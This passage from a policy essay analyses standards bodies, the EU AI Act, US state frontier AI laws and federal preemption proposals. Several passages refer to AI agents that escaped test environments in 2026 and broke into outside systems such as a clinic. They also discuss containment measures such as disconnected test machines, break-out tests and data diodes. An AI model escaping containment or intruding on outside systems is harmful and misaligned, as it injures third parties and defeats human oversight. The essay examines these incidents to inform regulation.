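In 2003, China announced that wireless equipment sold there would have to use WAPI, its own security standard. China had good reason to want a better standard, because Wi-Fi's original encryption was easy to break. But WAPI used a secret cipher that China shared with only about two dozen Chinese companies, so foreign manufacturers would have needed to work with one of them. China suspended the requirement in 2004 under American pressure.

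China submitted WAPI to JTC 1 for fast-track approval. IEEE's own fix for Wi-Fi security, 802.11i, was on the ballot at the same time. In March 2006, the national bodies approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI, which fell well short of the required two-thirds. China accused IEEE of unfair lobbying and appealed without success.

The objection to the cipher's secrecy came closest to being about harm to third parties. If independent experts can't examine a cipher, undiscovered flaws may expose people such as patients whose records travel over a clinic's wireless network. China weakened this objection by publishing the cipher in early 2006, before voting ended. The other objections were mostly about the cost of supporting a second system and the advantage China would give its own companies, though American chip makers also had an advantage to protect.

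JTC 1 accepted one overlapping standard and rejected another under the same procedure. The most likely explanation is that OOXML described files on hundreds of millions of computers, while few people outside China used WAPI. Adopters can sensibly consider how widely a standard is used, but that doesn't show which standard would harm bystanders. WAPI also remained in use after the rejection. From 2009, China allowed phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, and manufacturers began selling phones that could use both.

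### Overlap and delay in the AI committees

JTC 1 also oversees SC 42, the subcommittee that writes ISO and IEC's AI standards. Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating countries and 25 observers. In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes standards to support the AI Act. The American government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The centre, part of NIST, helps industry develop voluntary standards. It also has the job of resisting foreign rules that the government considers burdensome, so it has an interest in any dispute with JTC 21.

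Schiff finds that ISO/IEC, IEEE and the ITU each have more than 50 AI standards or projects. Some overlap directly. For example, ISO/IEC and IEEE both published documents in 2024 on dealing with bias in AI systems. A company may be able to follow both, so the documents don't necessarily conflict under ANSI's definition, but the company would probably do some of the same work twice.

JTC 21's overlap with SC 42 has a better justification. Roberts and Ziosi report that CEN and CENELEC will adopt some ISO/IEC standards directly, but that others are inadequate for the AI Act. One reason, according to the European Commission's research centre in 2024, was that the international standards mostly addressed risks to the organisation using them, whereas the Act concerns risks to people's health, safety and rights. If that is correct, a separate European standard protects third parties whom the international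 one neglects, and the WTO's exception for inappropriate standards should cover it.

The European Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025, but the committee missed that deadline. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed drafts that passed a public enquiry to skip the final vote, and gave the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts. Even so, the two bodies adopted the first standard, EN 18286, only in July 2026, more than 14 months after the original deadline.

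Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees describe a trade-off between speed and participation. Newcomers often reopen questions that a committee has nearly settled, and one interviewee estimated that it takes over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Each country has one vote in ISO and IEC, so large companies can gain influence by placing experts on several national committees. But OpenAI and several other developers were largely absent. They have less reason to attend than internet companies did, since their models can work without a common standard.

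Roberts and Ziosi warn that ISO's faster procedures receive less scrutiny and so make corporate capture easier. The OOXML ballot supports that warning. NIST is trying another approach, publishing "zero drafts" for wide comment before a standards committee takes them up.

The committees could also avoid some duplication by coordinating earlier. SC 42 has a formal link with the benchmark consortium MLCommons, but its links with government AI safety institutes seemed weak to Roberts and Ziosi. If SC 42 and the institutes develop incompatible tests, they may later need the kind of laborious repair that followed T-MPLS.

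### When experts can't agree on a test

A committee may also fail to agree on any way to verify that a system is safe. According to one member of JTC 21, if experts can't agree on an evidence-based method for a certain kind of system, a standard that defines a required level of safety gives that system no way to comply, and usually includes no statement to that effect. The AI Act offers companies some other options, but the member warns that these don't let them escape expert scrutiny. The member also says that agreement comes quickly when everyone knows that a technology makes a system wildly unpredictable.

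A voluntary standard with such a gap may do little harm to a developer who can follow another standard. If customers or the law give the standard more weight, the gap can obstruct a rival without anyone voting against it. For example, if a few experts still distrust the automated tool for attacking test networks after it has matched the human team in trials, the standard might recognise only human teams. An expert whose employer sells human testing could help bring this about just by continuing to object to the tool.

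The committee could instead give the tool an experimental status like the IETF's. Developers would use the tool only alongside a human team and publish what each found, and the committee would set a date for deciding whether the tool could replace the team.

That compromise doesn't suit every system. If no expert can describe evidence that would show an agent is safe to connect to outside computers, the clinic has good reason to want it kept offline, even if the experts disagree about how dangerous it is. The committee should still record why it provided no route to compliance. A developer can respond to a specific danger by changing the agent, but if the committee ran out of time, the developer needs to know when the committee will consider the agent again.

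## Common floors, uniform rules and accepted equivalents in AI law

A developer can abandon a voluntary standard it has no way to meet, but it can't abandon a law. A legislature that wants every developer to meet a common requirement therefore has to decide how much variation to allow. It can set a floor, which is a minimum that lets others demand more, or a ceiling, which is a uniform rule that nobody else may tighten or vary. It can also require an outcome, name one accepted way of achieving it, and let developers prove that another way works as well, an arrangement lawyers call equivalence.

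### Three designs for one isolation rule

Suppose a country writes the gap rule into law, requiring disconnected test machines and break-out tests. One developer runs two break-out tests instead of one. A second follows the filter rule. A third connects its machines through a data diode, a device that lets data in but physically can't carry any out.

| Design of the law | Two break-out tests (stricter) | Filter rule (weaker) | Data diode (different) |
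|---|---|---|---|
| Gap rule as a floor | Allowed, and a state may require it | Not allowed | Not allowed, because the machines are connected |
| Gap rule as a ceiling | Allowed, but no state may require it | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Required outcome with equivalence | Allowed | Not allowed unless the developer proves it contains agents as well | Allowed if the developer proves the same |

A floor that requires a specific method can exclude a standard that is different but no weaker. The diode might contain agents as well as the gap rule does, but the developer would have no chance to prove it.

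The floor and the ceiling differ only in how they treat the stricter standard. A ceiling normally stops governments from requiring more while still letting companies do more. But if nobody can require a second test that mainly protects the clinic, the developer has little reason to pay for one.

Equivalence gives new methods the best chance, but it leads to disputes over proof. Suppose the diode would save its developer $2 million a year, proving equivalence costs $3 million, and the regulator is as likely to reject the proof as to accept it. If an approval lasts one year, the expected saving is only $1 million, so the developer won't try. If it lasts five years, the expected saving is $5 million, which justifies the attempt. The regulator would still need the power to reopen the approval after a serious incident.

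### The European combination

The EU's AI Act sets a ceiling on what governments can require and accepts equivalents from companies. Its first recital states that member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act authorises them to. A country that wanted more documentation from makers of hiring software would generally have to persuade the rest of the EU. As an exception, countries may keep or pass laws that better protect workers when employers use AI.

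Companies have more freedom because they can comply without following a harmonised standard. Under Article 40, a company that does follow one is presumed to conform only with the duties that standard covers, so EN 18286 can support a claim about quality management but not about accuracy.

Developers of general-purpose models can rely on the code of practice in a similar way. Those that don't follow it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code when it opened for signature in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

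In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that developers who had not signed the code compare their own measures with the code's and explain any gaps. It also warned that they might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Refusing to sign is therefore lawful, but it means more paperwork, and developers are still assessed against the code. The comparison could be difficult for a developer with an unusual method, because the code may have no matching item. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026, so non-signatories faced little risk in the first year beyond the extra requests.

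### California, New York and Illinois

The American states have mostly written floors. The frontier AI laws of California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. California generally allows 15 days for a report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, while New York allows 72 hours. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as similar, but as the only one of the three to require outside audits.

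These laws resemble one another partly because more ambitious ones failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the bills that passed mostly mirrored what companies already did. Such a floor places little burden on careful developers. It mainly stops them from quietly dropping a commitment, as several did before the laws applied.

Supporters of state laws often call the states laboratories, as Brandeis did. State experiments are more informative when the regulated activity stays within the state, as it does when two states set different rules for employers that use hiring software. By contrast, the same few developers have to obey all three laws, so nobody can compare an audited developer in Illinois with an unaudited one in California. If the audits uncover faults, researchers will have to compare them with what the same companies missed in earlier years.

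### Federal pressure without a statute

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, normally depends on Congress. Congress can expressly forbid state rules by statute, or a court can find that a state rule conflicts with a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The executive branch then tried other means.

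Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes federal attempts to override state AI laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge these laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would implicitly displace a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted.

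The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law. EPIC is probably right that the documents alone cannot do so. An order can direct federal lawyers to sue, and a policy statement can set out an agency's view, but a court would still have to find that the state law conflicts with a federal law.

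Pressure on states may work without a court ruling, though. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law based on notices, before any judge had decided the lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC objected that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

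Legislators in both states may have had other reasons. But Fiefia told NPR that the White House hadn't explained its objection (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). If a statute had set a ceiling, Utah's legislators would at least have known what they could require.

The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't fill the gap. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump, and that it mostly covers voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. It isn't a floor, because a company can break it without breaking any law. It also isn't a ceiling, because a promise between companies and a president can't cancel an Illinois audit requirement. The accord may still help if auditors find problems a company would have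 missed.

### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

Congress has considered three versions of preemption since June, all linked to Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill preempting state laws, and Trahan eventually agreed.

Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States would have kept their general laws and their power over what happens after a model is deployed (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The main federal duties on frontier developers would also have expired after three years. Congress would then have had to renew the arrangement or let states regulate model development again.

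The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, is narrower but has no such limit on preemption. Section 9(b) of the bill as introduced in the U.S. House would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

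The meaning of "new" in this clause is unclear. A state could argue that its existing law isn't new, or that a duty already in the federal bill isn't new when a state repeats it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office suggests otherwise, because it names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets.

The three areas also oddly separate related safety rules. A state law requiring disconnected test machines would govern how developers run tests, not disclosure, auditing or reporting, so section 9(b) would probably not affect it. A state law requiring a verifier's break-out test would count as outside auditing if it addressed catastrophic risks. California might therefore be able to require developers to disconnect test machines, but not to require the check that finds a forgotten connection. Anthropic's test environment lacked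 that check.

The clause on incident reports isn't clearly limited to frontier models either, despite its title. If an agent from a smaller developer broke into the clinic, the federal duty to report wouldn't apply, and the state might not be able to impose one specifically on AI developers, though a general state law on data breaches would still apply. This gap could grow, because the Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power and spending but not lower them. If cheaper training made smaller models dangerous, only Congress could extend the federal duties to them.

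The bill would also limit the executive branch. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order under section 8. The order would first be provisional and lapse within 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary of Commerce made a new finding. The export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June had no comparable limits.

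On 19 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan released an outline that reverses section 9(b). Under it, more protective state laws would stand, and federal rules would displace weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no bill text had followed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes in December, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

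The three-year limit on preemption therefore seems to have disappeared. The July bill contained no expiry date, and a floor has less need of one. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia was still complaining in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI." His complaint fits the June draft, but the July version would be worse from his point of view because it would bind states until Congress changed the law.

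### When do different state laws cost more?

At the same event, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, gave an example of conflicting state requirements. Some laws require a service to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it would need to do so. He also worried that states would define AI products differently, and that small firms would leave states where compliance was too difficult.

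The age-verification example is a stronger argument for uniform rules than the number of laws. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline, so a second law of this kind adds little work beyond sending the report to another recipient. If two states require different forms and define an incident differently, the developer has to do the work twice. If one state requires data that another forbids it to collect, the developer cannot satisfy both.

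Congress could therefore make the definitions and the reporting form uniform while letting states set earlier deadlines or require more audits. This would address much of Schruers's objection without limiting how strict a state can be. It wouldn't satisfy a company that objects to the strictness itself, but that is a separate complaint about how much protection outsiders should get.

The concern for small firms also has little to do with frontier laws. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, praises the bill for covering only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models (press release, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Those companies can afford to have lawyers review three state laws.

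The tech trade group CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. About $561 billion of it would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. If preemption produced only half of that revenue, the total would fall to about $320 billion. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general (CCIA's analysis counted 131 enacted in 2025), so it can't show how much Congress would save by preempting only a few laws about catastrophic risks.

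The states' best argument is that they can act faster than Congress. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, told NPR that Congress "just takes too long" and that states see problems first. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the June draft's freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court against state protections. Companies could do that even if the freeze didn't cover the law they were challenging, and a state might drop a useful rule to avoid the expense of defending it.

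Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. His proposal is close to OpenAI's in how it treats existing state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan for "reverse federalism," in which Congress would write the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then preempt the states. But Butler would let states go further, with courts resolving direct conflicts.

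The two plans might therefore impose much the same duties on the day they took effect, but they would differ the first time a state noticed a danger that Congress had missed. The state would have to wait for Congress under OpenAI's plan, while Butler's would let it act and leave developers to bear the cost if it was wrong. Given how much isolation practices had to change after the incidents of 2026, the freedom to add a requirement is probably worth more than the certainty of a fixed list.

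### Do cross-border harms need national rules?

Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines." Fiefia accepts part of this. According to Keith, Fiefia would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

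The isolation example gives some support to this division. If a developer's home state considered only its own residents, as a national government might ignore foreigners, it would require the gap rule only if those residents bore more than about 34% of outsiders' losses. A state whose residents bore 12% would reject the rule, even though it is well worth having for the country as a whole.

Another state might make the opposite mistake. If it has 6% of the outsiders and no developers, it gains about $0.5 million from the gap rule and pays nothing, so it would want the rule even if the rule cost the developer $40 million. It might hold back for fear of losing the developer's services, but only if the developer could credibly threaten to leave.

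A national floor stops states from requiring too little when the harm falls on other states, while a ceiling stops them from requiring too much when the costs fall on companies elsewhere. Harm that crosses state lines is therefore not enough to justify preventing states from going beyond the floor. Supporters of a ceiling also need evidence that states are imposing excessive costs on companies elsewhere. The frontier laws passed so far provide little, because they mostly follow existing practice. California passed one even though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based there, which is some evidence that states don't always protect local companies at the expense of outsiders, though a law that requires little is easy to pass anywhere.

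The local half of the claim is weaker. When an employer in Illinois uses software to reject applicants in Illinois, the state represents nearly everyone involved and can weigh the benefits of a rule against its burdens. A chatbot that encourages self-harm may injure one child at a time, but the same model can do so in every state, and a developer that changes it for Pennsylvania may change it for everyone. The government that sets a rule should answer to both the people at risk and the people the rule burdens, and the size of the harm doesn't determine whether it does.

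Even a national legislature does not always represent everyone an AI system can harm. The agents that escaped from tests in 2026 also reached organisations in India and Australia, whose citizens cannot vote for Congress. A federal floor could still protect them, because keeping an agent inside a test network protects everyone outside it, but Congress has no particular reason to consider their losses.

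Separating development from use, as the June draft did, creates another problem because models still under development harmed this year's victims. An agent can leave a test in California and damage a clinic in Ohio before anyone has deployed it. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, has a similar gap. It covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, but the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

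### Who decides which law is more protective?

Trahan's outline would keep state laws that are "more protective" than the federal one. This test is easy to apply to a single deadline but harder to apply to a whole law. Suppose a federal law requires one audit a year and incident reports within 3 days, while a state law requires an audit every six months but allows 15 days for reports. Each year, a developer has one hidden fault and one incident. The fault costs outsiders $1 million a month until an audit finds it, and the incident costs them $200,000 a day until they receive a warning.

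| Outsiders' losses, in $ million a year | Federal law | State law | Stricter duty from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault waiting for an audit | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Incident waiting for a report | 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 6.6 | 6 | 3.6 |

On average, a fault goes undetected for half the time between audits, so the state law's more frequent audits save outsiders $3 million. Its slower reports cost them $2.4 million, so the state law is slightly better overall. This assumes that each day's delay in reporting costs $0.2 million. The federal law would be better if the cost were above $0.25 million a day, and nobody is likely to know the true figure that precisely.

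Comparing the laws duty by duty avoids the problem, because the developer has to follow the stricter audit rule and the stricter reporting rule. Federal medical privacy rules work roughly this way, letting a conflicting state provision stand if it is "more stringent," which they define by subject. For example, a state provision can count as more stringent if it gives patients more access to their own records. But under this approach developers end up with a combination of rules that no legislature chose and whose total cost nobody weighed.

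Even a single duty can be stricter in more than one way. Two half-day audits, for example, may find less than one two-week audit. A federal law that sets a floor should therefore specify what counts as stricter for each duty, such as how often an audit happens, how long it lasts and what the auditor may see. Otherwise courts will have to decide this case by case.

Under the Clean Air Act, California may set its own car emission standards if it determines that they are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency can refuse to allow them only on limited grounds, for instance because California's determination was arbitrary. Other states may copy California's standards but not write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) cites the Act as a model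 for sharing enforcement between federal and state officials. It may be just as useful as a model for deciding which state AI standards to allow.

Such an arrangement can also be fragile. In 2025, Congress and the president revoked three of California's approvals, and California sued. A state AI law that needed federal approval would face the same risk, especially under an administration that has a task force for challenging state AI laws.

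A duty-by-duty comparison works whenever a developer can obey both laws, which covers most differences in audits and deadlines. It fails when being stricter about one thing means being laxer about another. Suppose a state requires developers to publish complete test results, while federal law requires them to withhold details that would help an attacker. Researchers might learn more under the state law, but the clinic might be safer under the federal one. A federal agency that has seen the unpublished details can judge this tradeoff better than a court that hasn't. But the agency may want to protect its own rule, so a court should be able to review its reasons.

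Congress would also have to decide which law applies during the dispute. If a developer can comply with both laws, keeping the state law in force means it has to do some extra audits or report earlier. Suspending the state law could leave the clinic without a warning it needed that month, and a later victory in court wouldn't restore its records.
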